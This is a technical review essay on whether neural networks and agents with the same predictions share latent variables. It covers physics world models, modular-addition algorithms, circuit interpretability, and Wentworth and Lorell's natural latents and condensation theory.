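Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, describe an orbit that fits two laws. A body at distance r from the centre accelerates inwards at 1/r² under an inverse-square law like gravity, and at r under a spring-like law. Both accelerations are 1 at distance 1, so a body that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under either law. Even a perfect record of this orbit can't show which law is right.

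Releasing the body from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the laws, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the body is at distance 1.98 under the first law and 1.84 under the second. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 and the laws are equally likely at the start, an observer who measures one release will choose the wrong law about a quarter of the time. Averaging ten releases reduces this to about 1.5%. For a broad class of laws, Yuan and Liu prove that a learner can recover the true law to any accuracy if and only if, for every pair of different laws, some available experiment distinguishes them.

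### Hamiltonian and Lagrangian forms

Even when the data fix the acceleration everywhere, there is more than one way to calculate it. Suppose a mass of 1 hangs on a spring of stiffness 1, with position x and velocity y. Its kinetic energy is T = y²/2 and its potential energy is V = x²/2. The Hamiltonian is the total energy, H = T + V, and the acceleration is

−∂H/∂x = −x.

The Lagrangian is the difference, L = T − V, and it needs a longer rule:

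(∂L/∂x − y · ∂²L/∂x∂y) / (∂²L/∂y²) = (−x − 0)/1 = −x.

Whether these count as two theories depends on the test of equivalence, but a network using one would calculate different intermediate quantities from a network using the other.

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built a network that could learn either form. A separate part of the network learns a scalar function S of position and velocity for each physical system. A shared layer then builds 172 candidate terms from four vectors (position, velocity and the two first derivatives of S) and six matrices (the second derivatives of S and their inverses). Of these terms, 4 use no matrix, 24 use one and 144 use two. The predicted acceleration is a weighted sum of the terms, with the same weights for every system.

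The researchers trained the network from 1,000 random starting points and added a harder system every 10,000 steps. The order was a spring, a pendulum, gravity in one dimension, a relativistic spring and two invented variants of the relativistic spring. To classify a run, they fitted its S with c₁T + c₂V. They called the run Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs differed. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of runs looked Hamiltonian. From one-dimensional gravity onwards, the runs shifted towards the Lagrangian form.

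For the simple systems, these labels give little information about how the network predicts. The kinetic energy of the first three systems doesn't depend on x, so a network can replace T + V with T − V, flip the sign of its weight on ∂S/∂x and still predict the same accelerations. Both labels therefore fit the data equally well, and the 90% figure probably reflects a tendency of the training method.

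For the harder systems, Fu and colleagues tested whether combinations of a run's weighted terms could reproduce each rule's terms, which they calculated from the same run's S. The table gives the average R² over accurate runs.

| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented variant | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented variant | 0.93 | 0.87 |
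| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the Lagrangian is the only accurate description among those the network could learn, but they gave the network velocities, and Hamilton's equations require momenta. Momentum and velocity are equal for a slow body of mass 1, but in these four systems momentum isn't a fixed multiple of velocity, so the simple Hamiltonian rule gives wrong accelerations. They acknowledge that their coordinates prevent the Hamiltonian form from reaching a low error, and suggest letting the network learn its own coordinates. The choice of coordinates doesn't explain why the shift began with one-dimensional gravity, where momentum and velocity are still equal.

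The Lagrangian rule also has two terms, while the Hamiltonian rule has one, which gives the Lagrangian fit more freedom. This extra freedom is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because fits to two randomly chosen terms usually failed on new data.

### Whether the runs agree

Fu and colleagues compared what 50 runs had learned on each of the first four systems. They recorded each run's 172 weighted terms at 512 data points and calculated the first principal component, the single combination of terms that captures the most variation. Most pairs of runs had strongly correlated components, so the researchers concluded that the runs had learned the same underlying theory.

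But the correlation may only show that the runs have the same outputs. The weighted terms add up to the predicted acceleration, which is about the same in every accurate run. Suppose one run on the spring uses S = T + V and the term −∂S/∂x, while another uses S = T − V and the term ∂S/∂x. Each has one active term, equal to −x, so their components have a correlation of 1. Yet the graph of S is a bowl in the first run and a saddle in the second. According to an appendix to the paper, the first component mainly corresponds to the true acceleration in these four systems, which supports this explanation.

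Training on more systems provides better evidence of what a network has learned, because a rule that has to work for several systems has fewer redundant forms. Some runs that fitted the spring failed on the pendulum, and others failed on gravity or the relativistic spring. Runs with the same forecasts for the spring had probably learned different things, although the training is unstable and may have caused some of the failures. In one successful run, the number of terms that mattered for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as the network learned three more systems.

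### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (about 20 billion tokens). The transformer predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from a little new data. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose answers were linear functions of the Newtonian state, meaning the bodies' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. If the network organised orbits by this state, it should make similar predictions for orbits with similar states. Instead, it often made different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state, and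 similar predictions for orbits with very different states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. With 1% of the true forces in our solar system as training data, its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and searched for formulas that matched its predictions of the size of the force. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it didn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

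The comparison model had an advantage, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit if the planet is much lighter than its star. A planet twice as heavy would follow almost the same path but experience twice the force. So even a learner that knows Newton's laws can infer little about the size of the force from the positions alone, though it can infer the direction, which is always towards the star.

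The same paper uses the board game Othello to suggest what such networks learn instead. Transformers and other networks trained on records of games chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal next moves. Boards with the same legal moves are interchangeable for predicting which moves are legal next, although they can lead to different games later.

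### Replies from 2026

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from its activations. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a linear formula that used only the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance during fine-tuning.

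Fine-tuning can also exaggerate how much a network had already learned. In a supernova simulation that the networks predicted badly, a linear formula recovered almost no information about energy, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The network seems to have learned about energy during the fine-tuning that was meant to test it.

Linear formulas have a similar weakness. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) describes a method that recovered a pendulum's energy from three trained networks with correlations of about 0.97. The same method gave correlations between 0.17 and 0.91 on six untrained networks, with four above 0.7. Any network that retains the pendulum's angle and speed contains enough information to calculate its energy. Training mainly made the result consistent across networks.

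A linear formula can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it to predict. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learns new tasks, so their result and Internò's can both be right.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it only partly succeeded, since the best linear formula recovered positions from its token embeddings with an R² of about 0.86.

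They then trained networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. With two positions, a linear formula recovered the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999), but the shape and orientation of the elliptical orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, it recovered the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better long-range forecasts.

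These networks may differ less than one would expect from their names. Every star in this data set has the same mass, so two closely spaced positions nearly determine both the force and the ellipse. Each network therefore contains most of the information in the other, and they differ in which quantities a linear formula can extract.

More accurate forecasts don't always come with more accurate force predictions. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar transformer that received positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its representation of each body would change. After fine-tuning on a few force labels, the average cosine between its predicted force directions and the true ones was 0.544 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.337 for the plain model. Another version used the geometry between bodies and more than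 halved the first version's error in forecasting positions, but its force directions were less accurate. The force results come from one pretraining run per model, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

### Clocks and pizzas

In arithmetic, researchers can write out in full the algorithms a network might use. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two algorithms, both of which place the numbers around a circle.

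The clock algorithm adds the angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network can do this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points according to the trigonometric formulas for adding angles.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The method fails when the numbers are directly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, although their sums are different. Networks can deal with this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

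For a circle on which neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the scores for a candidate answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Because of it, the two algorithms can choose the same answer with different confidence, so they don't agree predictively in the strict sense. An observer could find evidence of the difference in the scores without looking inside the network. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

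Zhong and colleagues also measured whether small changes to the two inputs affect the scores in the same way, as the pizza algorithm implies. The similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in a standard transformer, which used the clock algorithm. They found sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they varied attention strength and network width, and some networks used neither algorithm.

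Zhong and colleagues checked one layer's output for every input and confirmed that the layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this check doesn't show how the layer does so, and explains the computation as a form of numerical integration.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers spaced at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together identify the answer. At this level clocks and pizzas have the same structure, but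 they combine a and b differently.

### Many explanations of one network

People can disagree even about a single network whose weights are all known. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs, A and B. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts of a network that could carry out the task.

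The researchers first tested each possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different input. If the match was right, the output would change as the algorithm predicted. Even though this test intervenes on the network, 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

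Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five increased the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

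Counting these explanations may exaggerate how much they compete. A circuit that works alone may only be a backup that the full network doesn't depend on, and many circuits probably overlap. Méloux and colleagues add that several explanations may be acceptable if people only want to predict or control the network. If people want a single explanation, they doubt that choosing the smallest circuit is enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

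## When one agent's latent variables translate into another's

Most of the earlier cases show that agents can make the same forecasts with different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's version of this problem and give conditions under which one agent's latent is provably a function of another's. The latent must explain everything two observables have in common, and each observable alone must reveal it. Real data usually meet these conditions only approximately, and the guarantee can fail if the agents' forecasts differ. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to models with many latents.

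### Recovering a latent from either observable

A coin toss selects a pack of cards with red backs or a pack with blue backs. Someone draws a card from that pack, photographs both sides, returns it, shuffles the pack and does the same with a second card. The observables X₁ and X₂ are the photographs of the first and second cards.

Alice's latent, A, is the colour of the pack. It is a mediator, which means that the observables are independent given its value:

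P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A).

It is also redundant, because each photograph shows the colour. In symbols, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it has both properties.

Bob knows that there are ten red packs and ten blue ones, each with a number, and his latent is the number of the chosen pack. This is also a mediator. The number determines the colour, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but not the reverse, because ten packs share each colour. Neither photograph shows the number.

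The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of the two observables and that each has a mediator. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant.

Redundancy is enough for Bob's latent to determine the colour. Given any value of his latent, the photographs are independent, so their colours are too. If red had a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 given that value, the two colours would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is more than zero. But the colours always match, so each value of Bob's latent allows only one colour.

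For the converse, suppose Bob uses the first photograph as his latent. Once he knows that photograph, it gives him no further information about the second, so it counts as a mediator. The second photograph would work equally well. So if Alice's latent has to be a function of whichever mediator Bob uses, each photograph alone must determine her latent.

The converse depends on letting Bob use such odd latents. If his choice were narrower, more of Alice's latents might be guaranteed to translate. For example, linear ICA can recover two non-Gaussian voices from two microphones, although neither voice can be recovered from one microphone alone.

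If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so they differ only in how their values are labelled. This holds for the coin and the urn if we split an endless run of undisturbed draws into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones. The long-run share of reds is then a natural latent, because each half determines it and the halves are independent given it.

The share of defective items in the factory is not a natural latent over the detector's flags, because the flags reveal only the rate of flagging.

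### Small errors in the conditions

The theorem also has an approximate version. Let H(A|B) be the average number of bits needed to state A to someone who knows B, and let I(X₁;X₂|B) be the number of bits that the observables still reveal about each other once B is known. Then

H(A|B) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|B) + H(A|X₁) + H(A|X₂).

Someone who knows B could learn more about A by looking at X₁. The uncertainty about A that remains afterward is at most H(A|X₁). Any information gained about A that is also available from X₂ is part of the dependence that remains between X₁ and X₂ given B. Any information gained that is not available from X₂ amounts to at most H(A|X₂).

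Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias and a uniform prior. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails, whichever is more common), and then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always match unless the bias is within about 0.03 of 1/2, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. Allowing 0.058 bits for each batch, Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

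This bound is loose. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits, compared with an actual uncertainty of about 0.04 bits. The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't explain why the two batches tend to have similar numbers of heads. It is still nearly a function of the bias, because only the bias has to be a mediator for this to hold.

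### What the theorem assumes

Both agents must divide the data into the same two observables, because whether a variable is redundant depends on the division. The colour of the pack is redundant over the two photographs, but it would not be if one observable were the two backs and the other the two faces, since the faces don't show which pack they came from.

Bob's latent must also explain all the dependence between the observables. If he only stores the observables' joint probabilities in a table, he may have no latent that determines Alice's.

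Neither agent's model gives a joint distribution for the two latents. The simplest assumption is that they are related only through the data, so that they are independent given both observables. This assumption makes no difference to an exactly natural latent, because the data determine that latent, but it matters more for latents that contain random noise. The inequality above does not depend on the assumption, since it holds for any joint distribution that fits both models.

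The theorem guarantees that a function exists, but the function may be hard to compute or need a long description, like the table that matches a million shuffled labels.

In a comment on the forum post *Natural latents*, a reader points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. For instance, an AI system that perfectly predicts the camera footage from a vault might have no latent that determines whether a diamond is in the vault.

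### Observables with nothing exact in common

*Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent* (2025) describes what data must look like for an exact natural latent to exist. The possible pairs of observations fall into blocks. Each value of either observable belongs to only one block, and the observables are independent within a block. The photographs have a red block and a blue block, and the natural latent indicates which block the pair is in.

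A little noise can join the blocks. Suppose X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a new coin flip replaces the copy. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) calculates that the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information. But all four combinations are now possible, so there is only one block, and the only variable both observers can work out with certainty is a constant.

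The same post relates natural latents to two older measures of what variables have in common. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that both observers can extract with certainty. Wyner common information is the size of the simplest mediator. If X₂ is a copy of X₁ with 10% of the bits flipped, the Gács–Körner measure is zero and the Wyner measure is 0.873 bits, while X₁ and X₂ share 0.531 bits of information. The simplest mediator is a hidden fair bit, which each observable copies with an error rate of about 5.3%. This mediator takes more bits than the observables share because it has to include details that neither observer can be sure of.

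The shared information always lies between the two measures. An exact natural latent exists only when all three amounts are equal.

### The price of a shared concept

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), from the same series, asks how small the errors can be when no exact natural latent exists. In its example, Alice and Bob watch an elephant in a room through cameras in opposite corners. The redundancy error for Alice is what Bob's feed would still teach her about the latent after she had seen her own. For any latent Λ and any distribution,

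I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error. The right side is the latent's information about both feeds, minus the information the feeds share, plus the dependence between the feeds that the latent leaves unexplained. For an exact mediator the last term is zero, so the total redundancy error is at least the Wyner common information minus the shared information.

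If the feeds are jointly Gaussian with a positive correlation ρ, this minimum is log₂(1 + ρ) bits, or half of that for each observer. Allowing some unexplained dependence reduces it. If the latent leaves a correlation of r between the feeds, the smallest possible redundancy error for each observer is

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

Setting r = ρ/(1 + ρ) makes the largest error as small as possible. The table gives the amounts in bits for three correlations.

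| Correlation | Information the feeds share | Simplest full explanation | Redundancy error per observer with full explanation | Smallest balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

As the feeds become more alike, the redundancy error when the shared information is fully explained rises towards half a bit, and it drops to zero only when the feeds are identical. The post's conclusion that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept is therefore true in the Gaussian case, but half a bit matters less as the shared information grows. At a correlation of 0.3, the redundancy error is nearly three times the shared information, so there isn't much of a shared concept to translate. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving only 7% of the shared information unexplained cuts the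 redundancy error by about 40%.

The half-bit error also appears when Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same biased die. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, a gain of half a bit of information. Longer runs provide more information about the bias but don't reduce this error.

For feeds with many independent features, the *Introduction* to the series previews a result in which the best shared latent keeps the strongly correlated features and entirely drops the weakly correlated ones. As two observers' views drift apart, a shared concept should therefore lose one component at a time instead of gradually blurring. The author calls this a toy case and acknowledges that the world isn't even approximately Gaussian.

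### Latents that contain noise

These results measure redundancy by how much one observable adds to the other's information about the latent, so they allow for stochastic latents, which even both observables together don't determine. Latents that each observable nearly determines are called deterministic. For stochastic latents, *Minimal motivation of natural latents* gives a weaker guarantee, that Alice can compute her latent from Bob's plus some independent noise.

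A reader of the 2025 post on stochastic latents gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. If both happen at about the same threshold, the temperature is approximately a stochastic natural latent, though nobody could read the exact temperature off the mirror. Whether the temperature is above or below the threshold is also a natural latent, but a deterministic one.

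Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a good stochastic natural latent exists, so does a good deterministic one. The 2025 post claimed a proof in which the errors grew by a factor of at most nine, but Alfred and Jeremy report a fatal flaw in one step in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. The proof was written with the help of language models and checked by computer. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Readers soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, extended the result to any number of observables, and showed that the constant can't be below 1.948.

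With a constant of 96, if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, then a deterministic latent exists with a total error below 0.1 bits. But the bias of the die has a total error of about one bit over two long runs, so the bound is about 96 bits, which is too large to be useful.

The theorem also limits only the total error. Suppose X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, and a latent reveals X₁ one time in a million and is otherwise blank. This latent explains slightly more of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ than a constant would, and its redundancy error is very small. A comment on Lorell's post shows that any deterministic latent that explains at least as much of the dependence has a redundancy error at least a million times as large.

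### Agents whose forecasts differ by 50 bits

The translation theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires the agents to agree exactly on the distribution of the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can go wrong when they don't.

X₁ is a random million-bit message sent through a cable, and X₂ is what arrives at the other end. If the cable works, X₂ equals X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is a million unrelated random bits. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the cable being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction.

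For Alice, the message is a natural latent, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the observables are almost independent, so an empty latent is natural, with errors of about the same size. The two latents differ by a million bits. With a longer message and somewhat smaller doubts, this gap can become exponentially large compared with the divergence, while the errors stay as small as one likes.

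A divergence of 50 bits is small only compared with the million-bit messages. After reading the message at one end, Alice is almost certain what arrived at the other, while Bob has no idea. By contrast, the classifiers in an earlier section had unrelated embeddings even though the divergence between their outputs was close to zero. Alice and Bob could also settle their disagreement by comparing both ends of a single transmission.

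Some readers of the post doubted that natural latents should be robust to such differences, because a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists think about a large system. One reader added that people with two incompatible hypotheses tend to keep a separate set of concepts for each, instead of looking for one latent that suits the mixture.

The post proposes building the latent by resampling as a partial repair. Each agent draws a new value of X₁ from its forecast given X₂, and a new value of X₂ from its forecast given X₁, and the latent is the pair of new values. According to *Calculating natural latents via resampling*, this latent's errors exceed the best possible ones by only a limited amount. Alice's new values nearly always copy the message, while Bob's are nearly always noise, so their latents still differ by about a million bits. But if both agents are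 told the value of the latent, their forecasts of the data differ by only about 100 bits on average. They therefore roughly agree about what each value implies, even though they disagree about which values the latent will take. The post later proves that a similar bound holds in general, but calls it mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

### Dividing information among many latents

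A single natural latent can't describe data in which some latents affect everything and others affect only a few observations. Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, scores how well a model divides its information among many latents. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them, and the score is the total amount of text fetched.

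*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Specifying the topic takes one bit, and each word takes one more. The table shows how many bits someone has to read to answer different questions. The row for a single latent isn't in Kirchner's post.

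| Arrangement | One word | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in a single latent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Storing everything in one latent compresses the whole data set best, but answering a simple question then requires reading more bits than necessary. Only the arrangement in which all three words share the topic minimizes the number of bits read for every question. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation.

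In general, there can be a latent for each set of observations, and each observation must be recoverable from the latents whose sets include it. The main version of the score, the conditioned score, counts only the bits a latent adds beyond what is already in the latents for larger sets that contain its own. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) reports Eisenstat's conditions for a perfect score. Any single observation in a latent's set must determine the latent, as every word reveals the topic in the example, and the latents must satisfy certain independence conditions.

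Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and X₃ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any one of the three contains 1 bit of information, any two contain 2 bits, and all three also contain 2 bits. A perfect score would require a latent shared by all three to contain −1 bits, which is impossible. Demski notes that even an approximately perfect score can be impossible in such cases.

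### When two condensations agree

If two models of the same observations both have perfect scores, their latents determine each other. For any set of observations, the latents in one model that contribute to every observation in the set are together a function of the latents in the other model that do the same, and vice versa.

The individual latents may still differ. In the word example, one model's private bit for a word could be 1 for "dog" and "saw", while another's is 1 for "dog" and "hammer". Neither bit alone determines the other, because the relation between them depends on the topic. But either bit, together with the topic, determines the other.

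Scores are rarely perfect, so Eisenstat also proved an approximate version, the objectivity theorem. Information from one model's concept may have leaked into neighbouring latents in the other model, so the theorem uses a somewhat larger collection of latents there and bounds how many bits of the concept that collection fails to determine. Leaving a latent out of the collection raises the bound only slightly if observations the latent doesn't affect are enough to recover the concept. For example, if the visible parts of a tree's trunk show where the tree is, a latent for the shape of one branch isn't needed. The bound also grows if the model violates the independence conditions.

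A one-to-one match between latents also requires, roughly, that there aren't too many latents, that a modest number of observations from a latent's set is enough to recover that latent, and that the sets differ by more than that number. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) tries to connect conditions of this kind to the conditioned score.

A random walk is an example in which latents are not well separated. A walker takes 1,000 steps, each one unit up or down with equal probability. Alice's first latent is the walker's position at step 500. Given that position, the two halves of the walk are independent. She then divides each half in the same way, and so on. Bob does the same but makes his first cut at step 480. Given his first latent, Alice's still has a standard deviation of about 4.5 units, so the two don't match. If his later cuts include steps 498 and 502, knowing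 those two positions reduces the standard deviation to 1 unit. A few of Bob's latents therefore nearly determine each of Alice's, but no single one has to. Both models explain the walk equally well, and neither set of cuts is more natural.

Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations. Given a natural latent, one can build a condensation by sharing the latent among all the observations and storing each observation separately. Conversely, the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one of a chosen set of observations together form a weak natural latent, which can be recovered from all but one of those observations. This latent is fully natural if approximately no further structure is shared by only some of the observations.

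There is little evidence yet about whether trained networks condense their data well enough for the objectivity theorem to apply. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. On artificial data with known concepts, sparse autoencoders, which extract features that are rarely active, came 86% of the way to the best possible score. They also did best on the openings of children's stories, but principal component analysis scored higher on a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. Kirchner hasn't tested whether two good extractions find the same concepts. Demski doubts that condensation is a good model of cognition, partly because it ignores how much computation is needed.

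### Condensation with program lengths

The notebooks in Demski's account come from an algorithmic version of the theory, in which latents are strings and the score is their total length. This version applies to a single set of data and doesn't need a probability distribution. Because it compares that length with Kolmogorov complexities, the choice of machine could affect the result.

Demski doesn't say how much the machine matters, but the invariance theorem gives a partial answer. An arrangement of notebooks for one machine also works on another if the notebook that the clerk fetches for every question includes an interpreter. If an interpreter for either machine on the other takes at most b bits, switching machines changes an arrangement's distance from the minimum by at most about 2b bits, the same bound as for two-part descriptions.

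An algorithmic objectivity theorem with bounds like Eisenstat's should therefore still hold after a change of machine, but only for large concepts. With a 300-bit interpreter, the extra 600 bits are negligible for a million-bit concept but could easily obscure a one-bit topic.

The simplest algorithmic version also has trouble with small amounts of information. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Gillen considers a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Ideally, one latent would record the 70%, like the model in a two-part description, and each bit would have its own latent. But a separate string can't be shorter than one bit, so 1,000 such strings take 1,000 bits, while the best compression of the whole takes about 881. The model can leave out the 70%, or it can store the bits in groups, but then answering a question about a single bit requires more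 information. Gillen describes a possible fix by Eisenstat, in which the shared latent generates a probability distribution used to score the others, so that a latent could count for less than one bit.
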